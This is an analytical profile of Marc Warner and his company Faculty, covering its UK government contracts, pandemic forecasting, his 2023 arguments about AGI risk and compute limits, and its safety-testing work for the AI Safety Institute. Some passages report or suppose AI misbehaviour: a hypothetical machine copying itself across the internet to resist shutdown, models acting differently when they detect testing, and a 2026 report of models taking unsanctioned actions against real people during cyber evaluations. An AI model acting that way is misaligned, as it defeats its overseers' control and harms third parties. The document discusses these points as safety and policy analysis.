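# Marc Warner of Faculty: views on AI risk and work for the UK government

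## Marc Warner, Faculty and its government work before 2023

Marc Warner is an English physicist and technology executive who co-founded Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies. He sat on the AI Council, a committee that advised the UK government, from 2019 to 2023. Since March 2026 he has also been chief technology officer of Accenture, the consulting group that bought Faculty. He believes nobody can yet show that machines as capable as people in every area would be safe. He also believes government and industry should use today's AI far more. Faculty makes its money from helping them do this, and more recently from testing other companies' models for danger.

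Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as translating text or spotting tumours. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that roughly matches or exceeds a human expert at nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be at least as general as a human mind and far more capable. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and red teaming means testing a model by acting as someone trying to misuse it.

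### From quantum physics to Faculty

Warner studied physics at Imperial College London and took a doctorate in quantum computing at University College London, which won the Stoneham Prize, according to Gresham College's *Dr Marc Warner*. He then held a fellowship in quantum sensing at Harvard. He told the New Statesman in 2021 that he came to AI there "through the kind of AI safety angle", by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom before Bostrom's book on superintelligence appeared. He had assumed the mathematics would be beyond him, but when he opened a textbook he found it much like the mathematics of physics, and in some ways easier.

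In 2014 Warner was deciding between quantum research and AI when he came across American programmes that retrained scientists with doctorates as commercial data scientists. He set up a British one with Andrew Brookes, a friend from secondary school, and Angie Ma, whom he had met during his doctorate. In his witness statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Warner (2023) gives 2014 as the founding year, but the New Statesman dates the launch to August 2015. The company traded as ASI Data Science before it became Faculty. ASI stood for Advanced Skills Initiative, not artificial superintelligence. Within two years the company had more than 40 employees, according to HuffPost's *Dr Marc Warner*. According to Faculty's *Putting AI to work for the world*, the founders started it because they thought AI would be "the most important technology of our time".

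Faculty advises clients on where AI could help, builds models for them and fits these into how their staff make decisions. Warner's pitch in 2021 was that many organisations had tried AI and got little from it because they had picked the wrong problem or never connected the model to the people who needed it. Faculty does not train its own frontier models. By 2023 it was describing itself, in the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*, as OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers install ChatGPT and similar products safely. A cap on the most powerful models would restrict Warner's suppliers before it restricted him, so although he depends on them, he has less to lose by calling for one than the head of an AI laboratory does.

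### Safety before large language models

Warner was raising concerns about AI safety before the ChatGPT boom. This matters because executives who warn about their own technology are suspected of advertising it. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Making sure Skynet behaves itself* (2019) summarises a public talk he gave that September (Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films). He argued that algorithms were taking over ever more critical decisions, that they sometimes fail in ways nobody expected, and that where systems are linked, one failure may set off others. He concluded that safety had to be managed both in each system and across society as a whole.

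The summary describes the problem but not the remedies, which Faculty discusses in *Safety from the start* (2019), a first-person essay published six weeks later. Its narrator, like Warner, had been a doctoral student in quantum physics. The essay lists four properties to engineer into an individual system: fairness, robustness (the model keeps working in the real world), privacy and explainability. A Faculty colleague went into more detail that same week in a session at a conference run by O'Reilly (2019). In that session, robustness covered estimating how uncertain a prediction is and checking whether slightly altered data would cause errors. Explainability meant working out how a model reaches its predictions, so that its makers could find and fix the ways it fails.

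The essay proposed that society start preparing for superintelligence early. It argued that civil society, not technologists alone, should settle the ethical questions superintelligence raises, and that such debates take years. It reasoned that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in a few decades, nobody would wait until the last year to begin work. It also considered the objection that we understand the physics of asteroids but have no idea what a superintelligence would be made of, and that someone who had tried to make cars safe before cars existed would have ended up designing high-friction horseshoes. The essay answered that nobody can be sure of having found the right foundations until a superintelligence exists, and by then it is too late to add the safety systems. It added that some of the tools, especially explainability and robustness, should carry over to much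 more complex algorithms.

The first half of that reply is stronger than the second. The essay mentions "very good reasons" for thinking that the tools will carry over, but gives none. A method that shows why a model predicts more patients on Tuesday may reveal little about a system that can outwit the people testing it. One premise also turned out to be wrong. The essay compares training to firing clay in a kiln, which permanently fixes a model to a single task, but within a few years the same language model could translate, write software and answer questions about law. This mistake doesn't weaken the conclusion, because if general systems were closer than Faculty supposed, the case for an early start was even stronger.

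Faculty had expected to wait about five years for its safety research to earn anything, but it found that explainability and robustness made ordinary commercial models better, so the research paid for itself sooner. Warner was still discussing these near-term themes, including bias and fairness, in Thoughts in Between's *Marc Warner* (2021), a two-hour podcast with the investor Matt Clifford. He called for legal limits on AGI in 2023.

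### The AI Council

The government announced the AI Council's members on 16 May 2019 in *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*. They included Warner, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the heads of several research bodies. The official page on the *AI Council* calls it a "non-statutory expert committee", so it had no legal powers, and ministers and officials were free to ignore its advice. Its remit leaned towards growth. The three main areas of focus were public understanding of AI (which included "tackling negative perceptions"), skills, and safe and lawful data sharing.

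The Council's main publications were the *AI Roadmap*, which made recommendations for the government's strategy, a survey of the British AI sector, produced with the Alan Turing Institute, and a study of legal mechanisms for looking after data, produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Council last met on 21 June 2023. *AI Council* (2023), a government notice published that July, explained that members' terms of up to three years were coming to an end and that a wider pool of advisers would take over. The notice credited the Council with a key role in the National AI Strategy and the 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

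The Council's stated aims do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its members sat as individuals, so it is not a source for Warner's views on AGI. In June 2023, weeks before the Council's last meeting, the BBC accurately described him as a "government adviser" who thought a ban was possible, but he was giving his own opinion, not the Council's.

### Early contracts and the propaganda detector

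Faculty's first link with the National Health Service (NHS) was a fellowship project on patient experience in March 2015, and its first government work came in 2016, by Warner's account. Most of the sums for its later work come from two 2020 press reports, Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining* and Armitage's *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm*.

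| Year | Public body | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (announced) | Home Office | Detector for Islamic State videos | £600,000 |
| 2018 | City governments | Fellowships for data scientists | £32,000 |
| 2019 | Digital department and Government Digital Service | Review of where government could use AI | £250,000 |
| 2020 | NHSX, the health service's digital unit | Data science and AI | £930,000 |
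| 2020 | Business department | Tracking the effect of coronavirus on industry | £264,000 |

Infosecurity Magazine also repeated a total of about £280,000 for seven contracts. That total cannot be right if the larger sums are correct. It matches the combined value of just the fellowships and the 2019 review.

The company became known for its Home Office tool, which analysed a video's pictures and sound as it was uploaded and estimated whether it was propaganda for Islamic State (Daesh). The developers had trained the tool on more than 1,000 such videos. Flood (2018) reported in *Government claims it’s used AI to solve the extremist video problem* that the Home Office aimed the tool at smaller sites because large platforms already had their own detectors, and that the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, said she might make its use compulsory.

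According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the tool caught 94% of Daesh propaganda with "99.995% accuracy", so that out of a million randomly chosen videos only 50 would need a human check. The share of flags that are correct depends on how rare the propaganda is. If ten uploads in a million were Daesh videos, the tool would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 50 other videos, so roughly one flag in six would be correct. A small site could manage that if a person checked each flag, but not if the software deleted videos automatically. The announcement does not describe the test behind the Home Office's figures.

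### Forecasting for hospitals

Faculty won its contract with NHSX through an open competition in December 2019 and signed it on 13 February 2020. On 3 March Warner offered NHSX's chief executive, Matthew Gould, more help with the new virus, and Faculty did the extra work under its existing contract. Four of the company's most senior people, including Warner, moved onto it full time. At first they and several larger firms, including Palantir, Microsoft and Google, gathered and cleaned hospital data that nobody had put in one place.

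The COVID-19 Early Warning System grew out of this. It forecast how many Covid patients each hospital trust in England would admit and what beds they would need, up to three weeks ahead. Its inputs included positive tests, calls to the 111 health line and data on people's movements. techUK's *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty wrote, explains the method, Bayesian hierarchical modelling. The model produces a separate forecast for each trust but also draws on data from other trusts. If admissions climb at several neighbouring trusts, it adjusts the forecast for a nearby one where they have not yet moved. In this narrow system, the explainability tools of 2019 showed users which inputs were driving a prediction and how earlier predictions had compared with what happened. The case study reports 137 trusts and more than 1,000 users, and Warner told the inquiry that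 NHS incident directors consulted the system daily when deciding where to send ventilators.

There is better evidence that people used the tool than that it was accurate. Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* reports that the tool was "112%" better than a simpler model at predicting admissions, but doesn't name the simpler model or the measure. An error can't shrink by more than 100%, so the figure must be a ratio of some kind. The praise from senior NHS officials that Warner cited to the inquiry came from a Faculty case study, although the officials had signed it off.

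The peer-reviewed paper *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* tested three fairly simple rival models on English trusts between August 2020 and April 2021. All three were usually more accurate than assuming that admissions would not change, though their accuracy varied by date and place. Because simple models could beat such a crude baseline, Faculty's figure does not establish how much its more elaborate method added. NHS England later stopped working with Faculty on the system. In his statement, Warner regretted that the capability had been thrown away.

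### Cummings, Vote Leave and the advisory meetings

On 8 March 2020 Warner made slides comparing the government's pandemic plan with hospital capacity. He wrote that at least 200,000 people would need a bed and that the NHS had about 100,000. He shared the slides with Gould and with his brother Ben, a data scientist in Downing Street. On 14 March he was in the room when Ben Warner and Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, urged Boris Johnson to drop the plan and move towards a lockdown. Marc Warner says he hardly spoke. Cummings told MPs in 2021 that without Marc Warner "thousands of people would be dead", and that he would have put him in charge of the whole response.

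Four days after that meeting, Warner attended the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel of scientists that advises ministers in a crisis. The *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) list both brothers among the "observers and government officials", who listened and could supply context while the scientists gave the advice. Warner told the inquiry that he was there to learn what data decision-makers needed and offered no advice of substance. The minutes list him under "NHSX" and do not indicate that he ran a company under contract to it.

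That access drew attention because Cummings had hired the company in 2016 to model data for Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. His private consultancy then paid Faculty nearly £260,000 over 2018 and 2019, and neither side would say what the money was for, according to The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*. Ben Warner had also worked for Faculty. Theodore Agnew, a minister with a £90,000 shareholding in the company, oversaw the Government Digital Service, one of the two bodies behind the £250,000 review, according to The New World's *AI firm hired by Vote Leave wins seven government contracts*. By 2021 Byline Times had counted 20 public contracts since 2018, according to Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’*.

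Faculty replied that it had won all its government work "through the proper processes" and had procedures to guard against conflicts of interest. The government said Agnew had declared the shares and had no role in awarding contracts to the company. Agnew later moved the shares into a blind trust. Warner said he had disclosed his relationship to Ben, informally when he started work and formally on 1 April 2020. He also told the New Statesman that Faculty had worked with government long before Johnson took office, that he had joined the AI Council under Theresa May, and that private clients often paid better.

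Warner's account of where the business came from is consistent with the dates, since the Home Office work predates Johnson's government and Cummings's time in Downing Street. The dates do not explain the £260,000. They also do not resolve the worry about access, because by Warner's own account Cummings asked him into the two small meetings with the prime minister. He told the inquiry that his presence was useful because Faculty knew the hospital data better than almost anyone. He drew the general lesson that the state needs "trusted relationships with very capable suppliers", because the best technology is now in private hands. He may well be right, though a supplier would be expected to say this.

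## Warner's 2023 warnings about general AI and his proposals for regulating it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The BBC, which interviewed Warner a few days later, reported that he had also signed.

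The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says the organisers kept the text short to make the most severe risks easier to discuss. It recommends no policy, so a signature reveals little about what the signatory would do. Warner described his own proposals to the BBC.

### The June interview

His argument had four steps:

1. People hold their dominant position on the planet mainly because of their intelligence.
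2. The developers of AGI aim to match or beat people at essentially every task.
3. Nobody can give a good scientific reason why such machines should be safe.
4. Building them therefore carries a risk, and society should be cautious.

Warner wanted strong transparency and audit requirements for AGI, more safety technology built into the systems and, "at the very least", strong limits on the compute that developers could use for them. He saw a strong argument that governments might one day decide "enough is enough" and ban algorithms above a certain complexity or amount of compute. He said governments, not technology companies, should make that decision. He thought the state could regulate narrow AI like existing technology, without these measures.

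The third step is a claim about ignorance, and Warner accepted that it did not prove the outcome would be terrible. He wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that builders would have to show a system was safe before critics had to show it was dangerous. Society usually lets inventors build and corrects the faults later. The first step makes AGI an exception, because people who had lost the advantage that keeps them in charge might be unable to correct anything.

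That first step is open to a challenge that weakens his argument only a little. Human dominance also rests on institutions and knowledge built up over generations, and Warner conceded in a lecture that November that an 18-year-old raised in a state of nature would be far less capable than a modern one. A clever machine might not inherit that advantage, but a model trained on much of what people have written starts with a good deal of it.

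One of the BBC's two objections was that worry about AGI distracts from present harms such as biased recruitment software. Warner compared this to asking whether cars or aeroplanes should be safe: "I want both." That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only one of the dangers is real, but the usual complaint is that governments have limited time, and his answer does not settle which law a parliament should pass first. At the British government's AI Safety Summit five months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) asked governments to prioritise well-established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models.

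The other objection was that heavy regulation would drive investors away from Britain. Warner's "long-term bet" was that safety would become a competitive advantage, since nobody gets value from an aeroplane unless its engines work. This holds for faults that a customer would notice; a hospital, for example, will pay more for a forecast it can rely on. The argument is less convincing for a small chance of catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, so a careless developer could undercut a careful one.

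### Why a powerful machine might not do what people meant

Warner gave a much fuller account in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a public lecture at Gresham College in London on 27 November. He began with an imaginary robot sent to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashes through the office door. He tells it to spare the door, and it steps on the cat. He rules that out too, and it snatches a cup from another customer. Next it tries to brew coffee in a burning kitchen and comes back charred. He then tells it that coffee is not so important if something physical is in the way, and it returns without any because it is raining.

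Warner argued that even a trivial errand depends on many unspoken trade-offs that nobody knows how to write down in full. King Midas had the same problem with his wish for gold. The stakes rise when people ask a machine to fix the climate or eliminate cancer. Warner called specifying goals that include human common sense an unsolved scientific problem.

The robot story was already partly dated in 2023, because a language model can list most of the things a person would object to on a coffee run, including harm to the cat, without anyone writing the rules for it. But a machine that knows what people object to may still give those objections too little weight when they conflict with its task. The story doesn't separate this problem from the problem of not knowing what people object to.

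Warner played clips of two heads of AI laboratories to show that serious people were worried. Sam Altman of OpenAI described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. The clips support Warner's view of how much is at stake more than his view of how the harm would come about. Altman said in his clip that accidental misuse worried him more in the short term, and Amodei's figure included deliberate misuse and conflict between people as well as faults in the model.

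Warner then drew a map with two axes, capability and generality. A chess computer is highly capable but narrow. He placed himself as very general and fairly capable, with ChatGPT somewhat less general. He then roughly compared machines and brains by compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic calculations such as an addition. The compute used for important algorithms had grown about a millionfold in ten years. He said the latest ones had used roughly as much as a human brain does in its first 18 years, though he warned that the brain estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Matching all human brains together would take far more.

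Warner rejected the idea that humans must be the upper limit of intelligence. He argued that belief in human specialness had held science back before. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe, biologists had to give up the idea that humans were specially created, and some physicists thought quantum mechanics needed a conscious observer. He knew of no scientific reason why a superintelligence could not exist, though he added that no one could say for sure.

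This is a good argument against assuming that machines must stop at the human level, but it isn't evidence that anyone is about to pass that level. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this whole view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies, and they object to treating AI like a separate species.

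Warner also disliked talk of gods and devils. He proposed thinking of a superintelligence as a "universal chess computer". A chess program has a goal, a board that represents its world and a set of legal moves. For a superintelligence, the board would be the actual world and the moves would be whatever it could control. On this view, it could be dangerous without being evil, because people cannot write even a word processor without bugs, and a bug in a system that optimises the whole world would matter much more.

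This is also why Warner doubted that people could simply switch the machine off. If its goal were to cut carbon in the atmosphere, people who earn their living from carbon emissions would have a reason to stop it. The machine would predict this and might copy itself onto every computer on the internet. It would do so because it could not cut carbon once switched off, even if it had no instinct for survival or rivalry.

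The conclusion depends on the machine being as single-minded as a chess program, and Warner did describe it as "myopically focused". A machine that also cared about obeying people would have a reason to let them stop it. He mentioned related research on machines that stay permanently unsure of what people want and check with them before doing anything doubtful. He was therefore claiming only that a working off switch has to be deliberately designed.

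### Green zone, red zone

Warner's map of AI had a green zone, for AI that people have used for decades and understand and control, and a red zone, where understanding and control are missing. He compared talk of "regulating AI" to talk of regulating physics, which covers both radios and nuclear weapons. He wanted Britain to go as fast as reasonably possible in the green zone, because growth had been weak since 2008 and AI could help with health care, security and renewable energy. He advised caution in the red zone and asked whether anyone should enter it at all.

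The division is useful, but Warner overstated the safety of narrow AI when he called it "completely safe". His warnings in 2019 had been about ordinary algorithms, and the biased recruitment tools in the BBC's question are also narrow. Narrow systems can also be poorly understood, since a neural network that only looks for tumours can be as hard to explain as one that writes essays.

He offered a two-by-two grid for the red zone. One axis is the time until superintelligence. He said the shortest forecasts were two to five years and the longest were a few decades. The other axis is how easy it will be to make a superintelligence care about people, which is the problem of alignment.

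His "pessimists" expect superintelligence soon and think alignment is hard. They want to slow the spread of the technology, end most research, and have a single international centre do the rest so that nobody has to race. If they are wrong, the world will have handed control to a few people and given up useful applications unnecessarily. Countries might also join the centre but secretly run their own programmes at home.

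The "optimists" think that superintelligence is far off, that alignment will be easy, and that today's systems may have little in common with the ones that eventually matter. They favour open research and wide deployment now. If they are wrong, the research brings what Warner called superweapons closer, and the deployment makes them available to everyone.

Warner suggested finding plausible policies for each quadrant, then choosing the portfolio that protects best across all four, but he gave no policies for two of them. Faculty's 2019 asteroid essay had in effect supplied one for the quadrant where the problem is distant but hard, which was to start safety research early and keep using ordinary AI in the meantime. If that guess is wrong, the research may be wasted or, if superintelligence arrives sooner than expected, finish too late. If superintelligence is near and easy to align, the main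 worry becomes whose wishes it serves. Checks on who may use it and who owns it would then matter more than a halt to research, but they would not protect anyone if alignment turned out to be hard.

A portfolio also requires comparing the possible losses, and Warner treated the two sides' downsides as roughly balanced. However, some are easier to reverse than others. A country that delays a useful technology can adopt it later, but nobody can recall a superweapon once the public has it. The strongest counterargument is that a halt may also be hard to reverse, because a small group with sole control of the most powerful machines might never give up that control.

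### Lessons from other industries and "human-led AI"

Warner looked to other fields for models of regulation and usually gave the critics' case as well.

| Field | What AI could borrow | Drawback Warner gave |
|---|---|---|
| Creative work | Copyright, which rewards long-term effort | Companies have extended it, possibly at the cost of wider creativity |
| Nuclear power | Proof of safety, in words and numbers, before building | Critics say it held back safer reactors while coal pollution killed more people |
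| Medicines | Trials before release | Critics say the barrier is so high that patients die waiting |
| Finance | "Know your customer" checks on who gets access | Large burdens on banks without a matching fall in fraud |
| Cybersecurity | Red teaming by paid outsiders | None |
| Aviation | Truth-seeking investigations after a crash | None |

The two blanks should be filled in. Red teamers find only the weaknesses they think to look for, so a clean result is weak evidence that a system is safe, and weaker still if the system can detect that it is being tested. Red teaming is also the item on the list that Faculty later sold. Aviation became safe because people learned from each crash, but the statement Warner signed implies that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no one to learn from it. The method is better suited to smaller failures that happen before then.

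Warner also described two ways to design AI that might be safer from the outset. One was to build more general systems from components that people understand, adding power gradually and checking safety at each step. The other was to enter the red zone directly, but with mathematical guarantees. He named several research programmes, including Stuart Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by observing their behaviour.

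Faculty's contribution was "human-led AI", which should be safe, meaning that a governance mechanism controls every algorithm's actions; modular, so that engineers can test and understand each component separately; and human-centric, with explainability built into the structure and the algorithms. Warner said Faculty was already using the approach to manage the flow of patients through NHS hospitals and, for commercial clients, to improve supply chains and keep machines running.

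These are sensible rules for a hospital forecasting tool, whose parts engineers can check one by one. Large language models are made differently. Warner explained in the same lecture that training adjusts up to trillions of parameters until the model guesses missing words correctly. Engineers don't design one part for law and another for chemistry, so they have no ready-made components to test separately. Researchers can study the network's internals afterwards, but this gives them far less insight than building it from parts they already understood.

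Developers can still put modules around such a model, like a filter on its answers or a separate program that approves its actions. This partly meets the first tenet, though the model, which does most of the reasoning, remains opaque. Even well-tested parts can go wrong in combination, as Warner warned in 2019.

In *Human-led AI* (2024), its digest of the lecture, Faculty placed the approach within the green zone of narrow models and wrote that the red zone "will require other approaches". Human-led AI is therefore a standard for the products Faculty sells to hospitals and businesses, and does not address the danger Warner described to the BBC.

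### What became of the compute limit

Warner sounded less sure of regulation in November than in June. He told the Gresham audience that Britain does itself great harm by regulating even housing and energy badly, and that poor rules for AI "could easily make the problem worse". He now presented slowing the technology as the pessimists' policy and did not endorse it. He had promised a version of the policy portfolio "towards the end" of the lecture but did not give one. He contrasted people who would build AI openly and step by step with people who would regulate to stop a race, and said that anyone certain of the answer had "more clarity than I do".

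He may have been leaving his own opinions out, since he had said the talk was meant to lay out the debate so that everyone could join in. His doubts about regulators are also a weaker objection to a compute limit than to most other rules, because an official who cannot judge whether a model is aligned can still check how many chips a company used and for how long. Warner did not make this argument, though it would have reconciled the lecture with the interview.

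That autumn, Miotti and Wasil (2023) developed the idea in more detail in *Taking control*, proposing a worldwide cap on the compute used to train any one system, a multinational AGI consortium and compulsory safety evaluations.

The most damaging objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger and becomes less reliable each year. As engineers find more efficient methods, models below the threshold can do what once required models above it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, relied on this objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and $100 million to train. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of the bill also feared that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine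 work while missing efficient newcomers.

This makes a fixed threshold ineffective. It is less of a problem if officials can lower the threshold, or can add a dangerous small model by name, as the EU's AI Office can. But each time they lower the threshold, the rule covers more ordinary companies, and an outright cap would hurt those companies far more than a reporting requirement would.

Lawmakers chose to require disclosure and testing above certain compute thresholds, without stopping anyone from training larger models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, the EU's AI Act requires basic paperwork for a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs. At 10²⁵, developers must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act apply above 10²⁶ FLOPs to developers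 with revenue of at least $500 million. SB 1047 would also have required a way to shut models down fully, but CSIS found no such rule in the newer state bills it compared.

Warner's milder requests had more success. By October 2026, three American states had passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois, the third, also requires large AI companies to have annual independent audits, ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported in July. The compute threshold is still disputed even for these lighter duties. In late November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, saying it was about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns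 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The idea of a ban still has supporters, though it has not become law. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called for one in September. A month earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed ways to slow development after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help create the tools for it. They define the limit by what a system can do rather than by the compute used to build it. That avoids Newsom's objection, but officials would need tests that reliably reveal a model's abilities, whereas a compute cap would only require them to count compute.

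## Faculty's testing for the AI Safety Institute and the dispute over its independence, 2023 to 2025

Three weeks before Warner's Gresham lecture, Faculty finished its first paid job for the government team that examines frontier models. The team had started earlier in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). At the AI Safety Summit that November, ministers turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out its purpose.

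### Four contracts

DSIT gave Faculty four contracts for this work. It awarded the first two directly, without inviting other companies to compete. Much of the work concerned safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

| Dates | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | AI safety research | £487,325 |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | Multimodal models, safeguards, biological data, spear-phishing | £1,054,475 |
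| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Survey of safeguards | £298,630 |
| Ordered 20 December 2024, for three months with an option of three more | Redacted | Redacted |

Contracts Finder (2023), one of the government's two websites for procurement notices, describes the first contract only as linked to "a unique capability Faculty have". Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) gives the legal ground that, for technical reasons, only Faculty could supply the services. Neither notice identifies the capability. The contract ended the day after the summit closed, and one of the notices links to the summit's web page, so officials probably wanted the work ready for the summit.

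Officials gave the same reason for the second contract, according to Find a Tender (2024). Contracts Finder (2024) lists the contract's four subjects without detail. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text, and spear-phishing is fraud that uses a message written to deceive a particular person. The paperwork looks rushed. The Find a Tender notice has the price where its title should be, lists the buyer as a ministry that the government had abolished eleven months earlier, and dates the agreement five days after the work began.

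The "only Faculty" justification is poor evidence that Faculty had a unique skill, because DSIT used the identical sentence for other companies. This also means Faculty was not getting special treatment. One of the other companies was FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that won the contract for biology evaluations in January 2024 for £235,084 (Find a Tender, 2024). Another was Turing Innovations, which received £160,750 for red teaming that spring (Find a Tender, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, 2024). Pattern Labs also got a direct award, for cyber evaluation, and its value rose from £195,434 to £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

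DSIT received competing bids when it did invite them. In 2024 Deloitte beat three other bidders for a £400,000 contract to write chemistry and biology benchmarks, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Imperial College's projects company beat one rival for a £210,281 contract to run a laboratory trial of whether language models help non-experts do biology, according to Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). Find Tender's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) shows that Deloitte beat two other bidders for a £950,000 contract in February 2025. The cyber and autonomy evaluations drew 18 bids. Rethink Priorities UK, a research group, won that contract, worth up to £5 million, in July 2025, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

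The eighteen bidders in 2025 show that Faculty's early start gave it no lasting hold on AISI's work. Faculty may still have had no rivals in September 2023, when few people outside the AI companies had ever tested a frontier model for danger.

Faculty won the safeguards survey through a list of approved suppliers, a route that allows either a small competition or a direct purchase, according to Contracts Finder (2024). It was to map how attackers might approach selected closed-source systems and what defences those systems had. AISI would use the results to judge the risk of people using the models for crime. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists the £298,630 as the estimated first-year charges and two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa. In December DSIT placed a further order on the same standard form, which it published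 with the subject and price blacked out.

### Testing models or setting standards

In February 2024, while Faculty was working on the second contract, Warner argued that AISI should not try to do all the testing itself. He told the Guardian, in an interview that Faculty AI has republished, that the institute could end up "on the hook" for scrutinising many models. He also said it had made a "really great start" and that he had perhaps never seen anything in government move as fast.

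Warner worried that AISI would be asked to test more models than it could handle. Britain had moved early, so other countries and the companies would look to it for tests, but red teaming takes skilled people's time and new models keep arriving. If AISI ended up "red teaming everything", a backlog would build up and some models would reach the public before anyone had examined them. Warner wanted AISI to write standards that other governments and companies could test to, which he called "a much more scalable, long-term vision".

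AISI partly agreed. In its update of 9 February, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. It acknowledged that it could not test "all released models" and would concentrate on the most advanced. The Financial Times had just reported that AI companies were pressing the government to speed up its tests. DSIT replied to Warner that governments had a key role in testing models.

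Warner was right about scale, since AISI can write a standard once and many testers can use it. But two red teams could follow the same standard and reach opposite verdicts on the same model, depending on their skill and how long they spent testing. AISI would also have to keep testing models itself to know what a good standard should contain. And if companies do the testing, each developer chooses and pays its own tester, so someone still has to check the testers' work.

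Faculty could expect to be one of those examiners, so Warner had a commercial reason to favour the plan. But Faculty could also lose work under it, because AISI was paying the company for the kind of work he wanted the institute to share out.

A backlog would also arise only if companies gave AISI their models to test. In April 2024 Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given AISI access to its next models before release, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Standards would not have fixed this unless companies had to follow them. Access then improved, and officials counted 16 models tested in the institute's first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*.

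In October 2024, AISI also set up a fund to buy evaluations from other organisations and "massively increase" its own collection, under a £2.3 million contract that Contracts Finder (2025) records. Outsiders would write more of the tests, while AISI would keep control of the testing and choose which ones to use.

The institute continued testing after it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 it had £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart expected about $10 million that year. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had deemed too dangerous to release, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. AISI avoided the backlog for Mythos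 by being selective and by growing.

Nobody had settled who should write the standards. In 2026 CEPA, a policy institute, described a "cacophony" of proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led forum, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported an American standards body, and Japan was leading a project for the G7. Britain gave part of the task to the National Physical Laboratory, its measurement institute, which received £10.5 million over four years for a new centre, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*.

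Two developments in 2026 complicate Warner's plan. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months, so a written standard may be out of date soon after other countries adopt it. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's own cyber tests, and it began to overhaul its evaluations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*. If a well-funded public tester can lose control of a test, spreading the work among many testers creates more places for that to happen. Having more testers also makes a common standard for running tests safely more urgent, which supports Warner's plan.

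### The conflict-of-interest complaint

Experts had already raised concerns with Politico about a possible conflict of interest in Faculty's work for AISI when the Guardian published *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) on 7 January 2025. The article described the company's various roles. Faculty resold AI models, notably OpenAI's, and advised customers on using them. It had also tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. It held contracts across government, including with the health and education departments, and was working on drones with Hadean, a British startup. Rainbow Radio carries the full article as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025).

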